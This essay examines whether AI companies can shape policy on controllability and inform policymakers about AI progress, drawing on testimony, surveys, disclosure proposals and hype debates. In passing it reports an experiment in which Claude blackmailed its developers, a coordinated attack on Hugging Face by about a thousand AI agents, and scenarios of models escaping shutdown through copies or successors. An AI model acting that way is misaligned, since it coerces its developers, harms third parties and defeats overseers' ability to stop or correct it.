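# Can AI companies influence policy on controllability and policymakers' understanding of AI progress?

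## The argument, and what would count as influence

Companies that develop frontier AI models (those at or near the highest general capability reached so far) try to shape government policy, as firms in other industries do. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Two of their activities are relevant to whether people will keep control of AI. They fund research on keeping AI systems under human direction, and they tell policymakers how fast AI is advancing. Policymakers here are legislators, ministers, senior officials and their staff. Some people in the field think these two activities can lead to better rules and that companies should do far more of both. Others expect little from either. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and the United Kingdom.

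On 25 June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, testified before the House select committee on competition with China. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) said that the United States could win the race to build "powerful AI", but that winning would not be enough because "we have to get safety right". By powerful AI he meant systems far beyond those of the day. He thought companies could build them by late 2026 or early 2027, IT Brew (2025) reported, which left Congress about eighteen months before they might arrive. In December 2025 his colleague Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate panel that such technology "will be built during this Administration".

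It is hard to say what Clark's testimony changed. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces the forecaster Peter Wildeford's account of the hearing. According to Wildeford, the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened the session by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning of a "rogue AI army". So at least one member had the danger in mind before Clark, Anthropic's witness, spoke. If Krishnamoorthi later votes for an AI safety law, it will be impossible to tell from his vote whether Anthropic influenced it. The same difficulty applies to the broader question of whether AI companies can change policy by explaining the technology and paying for research on its control.

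### What controllability means

Controllability is the degree to which responsible people can direct, correct and stop an AI system, and keep that ability while it acts. Keeping that ability matters most with agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. People may be able to instruct an agent at the start of a job but be unable to reach it an hour later. The word is often used for four narrower or different things, and a rule that secures one of them may do nothing for the others.

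**Stopping one system.** In September 2026 Representative Ted Lieu asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to certify that he could "turn off your models and agents, now and in the future", according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). The company can turn off a model on its own computers now by cutting the power. Certifying that it could stop its models in the future is harder, because a thief might copy a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), or the model might help to train its successor. Switching off the original would not stop the copy, which runs on a machine the company cannot reach, or the successor, which is a separate model with its own tendencies.

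People may be able to shut an AI system down and still be unable to correct it. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster, described to senators how this might happen. Kokotajlo said that about a thousand AI agents attacked the software company Hugging Face as a group, and that companies which automate AI research will have groups hundreds of times larger. Humans would then resemble the board of directors of a firm staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on AI-written explanations of what the firm was doing. The board could close the firm, but it would struggle to fix a fault if every report on the fault came from the AIs that caused it.

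**Aligning its goals.** An aligned system has the goals its developers intended, but that does not make it controllable. In an essay of 30 November 2026, quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Conversely, a system with bad goals can be controllable if it runs on a sealed computer that a guard can unplug. The difference matters for law. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposed that a court or legal panel might hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, or that developers might train the weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight, or both. An inspector can test the switch, but the trained disposition is an alignment property and is much harder to check. Amodei's example also shows why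 the definition refers to *responsible* people. A drone army that obeys every order is under its commander's control, but it will also carry out unlawful orders.

**Pacing the whole field** means deliberately setting the speed of frontier AI development across companies or countries. It is separate from controllability. If every company could pass Lieu's test for every model it owned, but each released a stronger model every two months, every system would be controllable and regulators would still never finish assessing one before the next arrived. Companies could also faithfully observe a legal waiting period between models, after which one of them switches on a system that nobody can stop. The benefit of pacing is extra time. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up* (2026) quotes Amodei hoping for "even an extra year or two", which would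 reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment.

Pacing is also different from a halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, proposes an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery with which governments could stop dangerous frontier AI development everywhere on demand. The team favours using it eventually, but notes that a halt gets harder to achieve as the technology spreads, because each new actor able to do frontier work must also agree to stop. Amodei wants to slow development but not stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

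### The case for trying

*Policy on the AI Exponential* is the main statement of the argument from inside an AI company. Amodei compares AI and government to the hobbits and Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. In four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the big AI companies, while Congress can spend several years on one law.

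He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic saw where the trend was heading but could not convince most policymakers, who thought of AI as a product comparable to a consumer app or to cryptocurrency. The company also did not know what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have produced paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore asked for transparency, meaning that developers would disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents.

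By June 2026 he thought this stage was over. He believed that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model markedly good at finding ways into computer systems, had proved that AI was now a matter of national strategy. He saw policymakers becoming more open to action but judged the early steps "at least a year out of step" with the technology. He modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Developers above a threshold of computing power would have to submit their models to a qualified third party, which would test for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Anthropic promised "substantial financial backing" for this proposal and for another on job losses, and called the two a first step "to signal our seriousness".

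Part of Amodei's own account counts against the simplest version of the case. He says that years of explanation moved few people, and that the mood changed because of a model that could do alarming things and a public backlash against unregulated AI. A defender can reply that Anthropic built that model and chose to disclose what it could do, so the company still supplied the evidence. Either way, the episode is better evidence that demonstrations persuade people than that forecasts do.

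Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. **Companies know things that governments do not.** Most frontier research happens inside the companies, so policymakers cannot easily tell how fast it is going. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made this point in November 2026 in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He was responding to a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. METR concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

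2. **Companies can convey what they know credibly.** Many listeners take company claims for hype, and checking them is difficult. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, to protect commercial secrets and to avoid handing rivals a recipe for going faster. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

3. **Policymakers who believe the companies act differently from those who do not.** A convinced legislator might write a bill, fund an agency of testers, or go back to the budget fight that was already on the calendar.

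4. **Controllability research widens what rules can demand.** A law can require a model to pass a shutdown test only if somebody has devised one that works. Lieu's certificate would mean little without a method for checking it that covered copies and successors.

5. **Company interests permit all this.** The company must be willing to disclose facts that may hurt it and to fund research that may lead to costly rules. It must also refrain from using its access to steer those rules in its own favour, the problem known as regulatory capture. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Since November 2026 it has also had public shareholders.

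Information and research can influence policy independently. A senator who thinks that Amodei exaggerates can still write a published shutdown test into law, because the test gives the same result whoever paid for it. A senator who fully believes what the companies say about the speed of progress, but has no reliable test, has few options between ordering disclosure and proposing a ban. Research on control may therefore matter even where trust in the companies is low, provided that outsiders can repeat it. Both routes still depend on the companies' willingness to provide the information and research.

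### Who doubts it

Doubters dispute different parts of this argument, and some think Washington will not act whatever the companies say. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* points to Congress's failure to make progress on privacy and social media, and concludes cynically that companies can propose sweeping ideas with little chance of passing and "still claim they warned Washington". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Axios that politicians say they lead but typically follow the voters. If he is right, a company that wants a law might do better to persuade the public than to brief a committee. Amodei's next set of proposals, published in November 2026, met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

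Other critics accept that companies may get their way but object to what they ask for. Amodei's June essay proposed blocking deployment. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, replied that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI, and do so globally. The November proposals partly met this demand. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that they include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to build its successor, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance further. They remain proposals for American law, and they stop short of the permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI that Representative Greg Casar wants. "Blog posts are nice," he replied. "Laws are better." If Casar and Amadori are right about the danger, a company could greatly influence policy and the resulting rules could still fail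 to keep AI under control.

### Influence, access and attention

Meaningful influence is the difference between the policy that resulted and the policy that would have resulted if the company had not acted. A company can affect whether a law passes, what it requires, or when it passes. If a law that was coming anyway passes a year earlier because of a company, the company's influence is that year, which is a lot if Amodei is right about the pace of the technology. Preventing a law can also count as influence. Amodei wrote two public letters about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risks, and describes his feelings about the bill as mixed. The governor vetoed it. If the letters affected that outcome, that would be influence too.

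Access is much easier to observe than influence. On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council, and Amodei told it that poorly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. Few lobbyists get such a hearing. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI.

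Getting policymakers' attention is closer to influence, but it isn't enough. At a House roundtable with AI executives in April 2026, many members openly worried about Anthropic's disclosures on Mythos. Representative Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The members had plainly heard the message, but Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put common-sense guardrails in place, according to WTOP News' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

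The most likely mistake is to credit a company with a law that it supported but that would have passed anyway. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass three state transparency laws: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. It may have, but their passage alone doesn't show this, because the bills might already have had the votes. Better evidence would be a clause that was added to a bill after Anthropic proposed it and that no one else was asking for, or an opponent who switched sides because of something the company showed them.

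### Why the chances multiply

A little arithmetic shows how a company can be prominent and still change little. Suppose that it wants one particular rule. Let the chance that the relevant legislators hear its warning be 0.8, the chance that they believe it, once they have heard it, 0.4, and the chance that they enact the rule, once they believe, 0.2. The numbers are illustrative and come from no study. The chance that the warning gets all the way through is

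0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.064,

or about 0.06, roughly one in sixteen. The company in this example is heard four times out of five, and its press cuttings would look impressive.

The product also indicates that a company that already has plenty of meetings would gain more by raising the chance of belief or action than by getting more meetings. Raising the chance of being heard from 0.8 to 1 lifts the overall chance only to 0.08. The same increase of 0.2 lifts it to about 0.10 if applied to the chance of belief, and to about 0.13 if applied to the chance of action.

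The calculation is correct because each figure assumes that the previous step has succeeded. Surveys seldom measure the steps that way, and multiplying their figures can mislead because the steps may not be independent. Suppose that separate polls of 100 legislators found 80 who had heard the warning, 40 who believed it and 20 who would vote for the rule. Multiplying those shares gives about 6 per cent again, but the share of legislators in all three groups could be anywhere from zero to 20 per cent. All 20 supporters might be believers who had listened to the company, or they might all be sceptics who were following angry voters.

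The chances of the three steps are likely to rise and fall together. A legislator who already worries about AI is more likely to invite the company, believe it and vote for the rule, and a public accident can raise all three chances at once. But raising one chance can also lower another. If a more lurid warning raises the chance of being heard to 0.95 but cuts the chance of being believed to 0.25, the overall chance falls to about 0.05.

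Even the 0.06 overstates counterfactual influence, because the rule might have passed without the company. If other pressures give it an even chance of passing by an independent route, the company's warning makes a difference only in the half of cases where that route fails, and its contribution drops to about 0.03. Something similar may apply to the legislation that Amodei is now asking for. The Business Times reported that sweeping Democratic victories in the November 2026 midterm elections, along with growing public concern about AI, had made a safety law more likely. Those causes would deserve part of the credit for a law passed in 2027, whatever the essays contributed.

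## What policymakers know and believe about AI progress

A policymaker may misjudge the speed of AI progress because she has not absorbed what is already public, or because AI companies have not released the facts that would correct her. Anyone who knows the subject can brief her on public facts, but unreleased facts reach her only if a company publishes them, by choice or because a law requires it. The premise that companies know things governments do not is strictly about unreleased facts, but people who want companies to educate policymakers usually have both problems in mind. The evidence that companies hold relevant unreleased facts is much stronger than the evidence about what policymakers believe.

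### National security officials

The most detailed survey covers American national security. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 practitioners and policymakers, 87 per cent of whom serve or have served in the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey. It sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, took suggestions for other people to invite, and collected answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026.

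The median respondent expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, by 2032. Four in five expected it by 2035. The median forecast for AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains was 2038, although twenty respondents said AI would never reach that level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters.

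The survey also asked an open question about the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. Nearly everyone who answered thought that the community underestimates the pace of progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Some also thought that leaders overrate today's models and underrate the difficulty of fitting them into military equipment. The survey is direct evidence of what 111 interested people believe, but only secondhand evidence of what everyone else believes. The question's wording also invited respondents to name a gap whether or not they had noticed one.

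More than 93 per cent of the sample had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample may overrepresent people who think the subject is important. It also includes few people from the legislature. Of the respondents with government experience, 17 per cent (about 16 people) had worked in or for Congress.

The respondents disagreed widely about the risk of losing control of AI. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. The most quoted result is that 61 per cent put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at or above the level they think society should accept. That is about 34 of the 56 people who gave a concrete answer to both questions. Of those 34, 25 put the risk clearly above the acceptable level,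 while nine picked the same range of probabilities for both answers, so their estimate of the risk could be slightly below it.

The Future of Life Institute supported the survey. In October 2025 this nonprofit published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Its support does not discredit the numbers, which the report presents with their limitations, but the publicity was less careful. According to the press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 33 per cent of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026) records that the lead author said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" of it. The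 report supports neither statement, because 33 per cent was the median estimate, which means that half the respondents put the chance at one in three or lower. A legislator's aide is more likely to read the press release than the report, and would get a wrong idea of what officials think.

Opinions may have changed since the survey. Its lead author, quoted by Mauro, says it opened just after the announcement of Claude Mythos and closed just before the public learned of the Hugging Face attack.

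### Members of Congress and their staff

An independent researcher with a budget of a few hundred dollars has produced the closest thing to a census of Congress's views on AI. In January 2026, the researcher had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for every member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o then used those statements to score how seriously each member took AGI, how concerned they were about human extinction, and how much they focused on competition with China. Only about 20 of the 535 members appeared to take AGI seriously. The search found no substantial statements about AI from 151 members.

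The scores measure what politicians say in public, which is a poor guide to what they know. A member who never mentions AGI may have never heard of it or prefer to talk about the issues her voters raise. The researcher also admitted that the scores were noisy, and the list of 20 has visible mistakes. For example, it includes one member who said only that AI is likely to be among the century's most consequential technologies.

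The list also leaves out three members of Congress who have said much more. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* collected their remarks from the June 2025 hearing at which Jack Clark testified. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said that anybody who feels no urgency about the issue "is not paying attention". Neal Dunn, also a Republican, brought up an experiment in which Claude blackmailed its developers. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, proposed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI. The hearing has its own bias, since members who sit on a committee about rivalry with China have more reason than most to study AI, and staff often draft members' questions, but 20 still looks like an undercount.

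Much larger surveys exist, but on a different question. Penta Group, a firm that sells political research to companies, surveyed 2,060 people between 3 February and 20 April 2026. Its report *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) describes them as federal policymakers, senior staff and "key opinion formers", and the last group may include people with no say in making rules. When asked which areas most needed more federal regulation, 51 per cent put AI in their top three. Cryptocurrency came next, with 34 per cent.

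Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports that six in ten respondents to the same survey used AI at least once a day. Twenty-seven per cent said that it informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. More Republicans (69 per cent) than Democrats (57 per cent) used it daily.

Neither result shows what these people think about the pace of AI progress. Someone may want AI regulated because of fake videos or electricity prices near data centres, and have no view about what models will be able to do in 2028. Daily use of AI is also a weak sign of understanding, and Britain is the clearest example of why.

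### Why public information goes unread

Leticia García Martínez of the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons, about as many sat in the Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimates in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80 to 85 per cent were only somewhat familiar with AI, and that their experience of it was mostly occasional help from a chatbot with tasks such as writing a speech.

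This percentage is a campaigner's impression from more than a year ago, with no questionnaire or definition of "somewhat familiar" behind it. The people who accepted a briefing may have been unusually interested in AI, or unusually aware that they knew little about it, so the percentage could be too high or too low. But García Martínez had 45 minutes with most of them, and her account of why they knew so little is more useful than the percentage.

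Lack of staff was the main cause. A member of the Commons typically has three to five staff members, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some members of the Lords have none. The staff whom García Martínez met often said that they wanted to learn more about AI but had no time. The information that does reach these offices is lopsided. Several parliamentarians told her that technology firms often lobby them about AI's benefits. Through this lobbying, companies are already educating policymakers about AI, but mostly about what it can do for the economy and public services.

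The American executive branch is short of expertise. Respondents to the national security survey complained that senior officials lacked technical knowledge, and several blamed habit as much as staffing. They described colleagues who were just starting to discuss questions that specialists had discussed years earlier, and who assumed there was still time to plan.

Personal experience with AI also misleads people about its progress. One British staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" American officials use AI more, but in Penta's survey the most common uses were background research, writing and editing, and brainstorming. Models summarise bills better in 2026 than they did in 2024, but users may notice little beyond fewer mistakes. Much of the recent change has been in long tasks that models carry out alone, which people who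 only ask for summaries never see. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours.

None of these projects set out to sample American state legislators, European Union institutions or Chinese officials. Leaving out the states matters because California, New York and Illinois have passed AI transparency laws while Congress has not. Members of the devolved British legislatures come closest to a regional sample, but García Martínez does not report their answers separately.

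### What only the companies can see

A company uses its new models internally before it sells them, so it learns how far they are speeding up its own research before outsiders do. Public benchmarks record how many of a fixed set of tasks a model completes, so they can't show outsiders how much of the company's research the model is doing. Anthropic makes this argument and concludes that the evidence has to come from inside companies like itself. Anthropic has an interest in being seen as indispensable, but outsiders can check its reasoning, which is sound. Some benchmarks are also becoming too easy for new models. METR said that Mythos Preview was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

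*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) gives the fullest account of what governments cannot see. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces better AI systems, until years of progress take months or less. The paper's 22 authors want policymakers to consider requiring AI companies to report a standard set of indicators to governments and outside auditors. The authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in the field, and senior people at two companies that the requirement would cover, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

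Some of the indicators would help to estimate whether an explosion is likely. That depends largely on what economists call the returns to research effort, written *r*. Roughly, *r* is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1.

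Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if AI did all the research, *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half.

The range from 1.2 to 1.9 is wide enough to matter for policy. In the simplest version of the model, research is fully automated, the number of AI researchers grows in step with software efficiency, and neither chips nor data run short. If *g* is the pace of progress, it then changes at the rate

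d*g*/d*t* = ((*r* − 1) / *r*) × *g*²,

and the time it takes to rise tenfold from a starting pace *g*₀ is

0.9 × *r* / ((*r* − 1) × *g*₀).

This comes to 1.9/*g*₀ if *r* is 1.9 and 5.4/*g*₀ if *r* is 1.2, nearly three times as long. To better estimate how much time it had to pass a law, a government would need to know how companies divide their research spending among human staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research. Only the companies have that information. The government would also need to know whether experiments require proportionally more computing power as models grow, since that might prevent an explosion altogether.

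Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient, to show whether the acceleration has begun. They want reports on how companies supervise the AI systems that do their research, including how a company decides to give such a system a wider role, where it relies on one for high-stakes research decisions, and what incidents have occurred.

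Existing laws do little to make companies disclose this information. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require some disclosure. But Chan and colleagues say that current mandatory frameworks either do not adequately cover AI used for a company's internal research or do not specify which indicators to report. They therefore raise stronger options, such as having independent evaluators test a system before the company uses it internally, or having auditors work permanently inside certain companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants.

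### What the companies have volunteered

Anthropic has published some of this information voluntarily. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude carries out with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, that share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic has acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. The company also reports that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Both figures may be right, but legislators will form different pictures of how much of the work AI does depending on which one they hear.

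OpenAI chose other measures. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) explains that OpenAI meant its coding agents could handle well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That ratio measures how much the agents ran, but not how much of their work was good.

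In the announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it publishes such information because democratic control of AI requires informed debate, which people cannot have about systems whose development they cannot see. Fortune (2026) called the level of detail unusual and highlighted OpenAI's admission that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems improve themselves without human researchers. A company interested only in impressing investors might have left out this admission.

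Google has been vaguer. Chan and colleagues quote its statement that staff use AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". The statement includes no number that could be tracked from quarter to quarter.

A government cannot combine a share of research led by AI, a ratio of workdays and a general description into a picture of the industry, or even tell from them which of the three companies has automated the most. This unevenness is unsurprising, because each company chooses what to measure and when to publish, and can stop whenever the figures become awkward. The drawbacks of disclosure also fall mainly on the company that discloses. Fear of helping rivals was one reason for Anthropic's redactions to METR's review, and it would matter less if every company had to report the same things.

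Companies can publish information without anyone in government reading it. Once Anthropic posts its index, the 26 per cent figure is public, but a parliamentarian with three staff members has no time to read it or much of the other material available. Better disclosure would most help the specialists in government who are paid to read it, and respondents to the national security survey say there are too few of them.

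### Ignorance or a different judgment

Some policymakers may understand the pace of AI well and still want to go faster. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon had considered the alignment problem and decided that falling behind was worse, so a briefing on alignment would repeat an argument it has already rejected.

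News of rapid progress may even strengthen the case for moving fast. Representative Rick Crawford, a Republican, has said that the AI race with China "is moving much faster than many think". Anthropic wants Congress to believe something similar about the pace, but Crawford takes it as a reason to worry about losing the race. In the January 2026 coding of Congress, members of both parties tied AI closely to China. Awareness of AGI did not clearly differ by party, but the members most worried about extinction were mostly Democrats. If these crude scores are roughly right, knowing that powerful AI may be near does not determine what a politician wants to do about it.

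Respondents to the national security survey also disagreed about how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of AI leadership. The limit was below 1 per cent for 35 per cent of respondents, while 12 per cent would accept a risk of 20 per cent or more. People who disagree by that much could study the same evidence about AI models and still want opposite policies. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, write in the foreword that the national security community already has a largely correct view of AI, but that this has not been enough to make its institutions act.

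Policymakers also differ in their factual beliefs, not only in their judgments. One British parliamentarian told García Martínez that if a company were building an AI system with unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it". Evidence about how companies behave could change that belief. Knowledge may also change what people care about. Three of the members of Congress most concerned with AI safety have technical training: Bill Foster used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. It's hard to conclude much from three people, though, and Beyer was presumably worried or curious about AI before he enrolled.

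There is a strong case that AI companies have raw data that governments lack. Companies know how much of their research AI does, what it costs and what has gone wrong, and current law does not make them report most of it. They know much less about where the automation of AI research is leading. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI and Anthropic staff, call the evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary. They find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would prevent one, and no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow it down. Company executives can give Congress useful measurements, but their forecasts depend on questions that their own researchers have not settled.

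The evidence that policymakers underestimate the pace of AI progress is weaker. It comes from specialists describing their colleagues, a campaigner describing her meetings, and a language model's search for public remarks. The two surveys, the coding and the briefings did not test a representative group of legislators on how fast AI is improving. A pollster could do this cheaply by asking members and their staff how much of Anthropic's code AI writes, or how long a task the best models can finish alone, and comparing the answers with the published figures. If most guesses were far too low, companies could teach policymakers something about the pace of progress. If the guesses were about right and the same people still opposed any slowdown, more briefings on it would probably not change their minds.

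## Why company claims are taken for hype, and how they have fared

In October 2024 an opinion article in Time reported that policymakers in Washington had mostly dismissed AGI as marketing hype, or as a metaphor that nobody meant literally. The article cited a Senate hearing the month before as a sign of change. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, testified there that the leading companies were treating AGI as "an entirely serious goal". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said that the witnesses had less of an interest than company executives in "painting that rosy picture". Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat chairing the hearing, said that AGI was very far from science fiction, and that the lesson of social media was "don't trust Big Tech". The companies had never hidden their goal, but the two senators gave it more weight when people with less to gain described it.

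Hype is a claim about AI's abilities that goes beyond the evidence, made because the speaker gains if people believe it. Accusing a company of hype therefore means accusing it of both exaggeration and a motive, and proving the motive doesn't prove the exaggeration. Critics use the word for four complaints. Some say that companies inflate their claims to attract investors, or that their staff sincerely overrate what they are building. Both complaints require the claims to be wrong. Others say that companies advertise their AI's danger as proof of its power, or spread fear to win rules that burden their rivals, which a company could do even with accurate claims.

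### Claims inflated for investors

In June 2025, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in *AI's False Gods* (2025) that the mythology around AGI "masks the shallowness of today's AI models" by suggesting that breakthroughs are imminent. *The AGI Mythology*, also from the institute, describes the promise to transform society as central to the companies' sales pitch to investors. *The Myth of AGI* (Bender, 2025) opens with the investor Masayoshi Son saying that AGI was coming "very, very soon" at President Trump's announcement of the Stargate infrastructure project on 21 January 2025.

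In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* (2026), Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, takes the charge of hype further, arguing that belief in an imminent AI revolution is inflating a financial bubble. The big technology companies expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, increasingly with borrowed money, and many of the loans fall due within a few years. Even if AI does transform the economy, a crash could follow if it does so more slowly than markets expect. Scherer also doubts that AI will transform the economy. He finds no measurable gain in national productivity, and cites a 2025 experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers by 19 per cent while the programmers thought they were working faster.

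The usual reply to the charge of hype is that customers are paying. *Beyond the AI hype* is a 2025 guide for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. It concedes that many firms attach the label "AI" to products that have little to do with it, and that investors valued OpenAI at about 46 times its yearly revenue, compared with about 12 times for software companies in general. But it argues that the leading companies' revenue was real and growing.

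That revenue has since grown sharply. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) relays a report, from unnamed sources, that by August 2026 Anthropic was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year, more than seven times its rate at the end of 2025. In May, investors had valued the company at $965 billion, about 21 times its annual revenue rate at the time. Anthropic also reportedly made an adjusted operating profit in its latest quarter, whereas Scherer had written that all the leading developers were losing billions of dollars a year.

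Revenue on this scale is hard to reconcile with the view that today's models are shallow, since businesses keep buying them, but it is much weaker evidence about AGI. A company can sell a very good coding tool and still be wrong about what it will build in 2028, and companies tend to make such predictions when they are raising money.

### Danger as advertising

The theory that AI companies advertise by frightening people dates back to at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote passable English, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) described how many people suspected that OpenAI expected more news coverage, and more respect for its safety work, if journalists could write that its AI was dangerous. OpenAI had given journalists access to the model it was keeping from everyone else. MIT Technology Review reported that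 some researchers thought withholding the model was a smart precaution, while others called it a publicity stunt.

Critics revived the theory in April 2026, when Anthropic said it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Anthropic's Mythos*, Trent asked whether this was "carefully crafted hype" and likened such announcements to catnip for the technology press. Small (2026) reported on 10 April, in *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable 'Weapons We Can't Even Envision'*, that critics saw a marketing ploy.

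Small's headline shows how press coverage can make a company seem to be the source of hype. It attributes to Anthropic a phrase about weapons that came from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher quoted in the article. A legislator who saw only the headline would have blamed the company for the most extravagant sentence in the story.

In August 2026, the technology investor Gavin Baker unintentionally argued against the theory that AI companies' warnings are advertising. On a podcast, he blamed Amodei's warnings for the public's dislike of AI, which he thought was feeding opposition to data centres and making business harder for AI companies. If Baker is right, the warnings are poor advertising for the industry, although one company might still benefit from a reputation for candour. According to Kahn, Amodei replied that warnings were not the main cause of the public's dislike. He called it a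 crisis of trust, and said the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

### Fear as a route to favourable rules

In October 2025 Jack Clark published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company mainly for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

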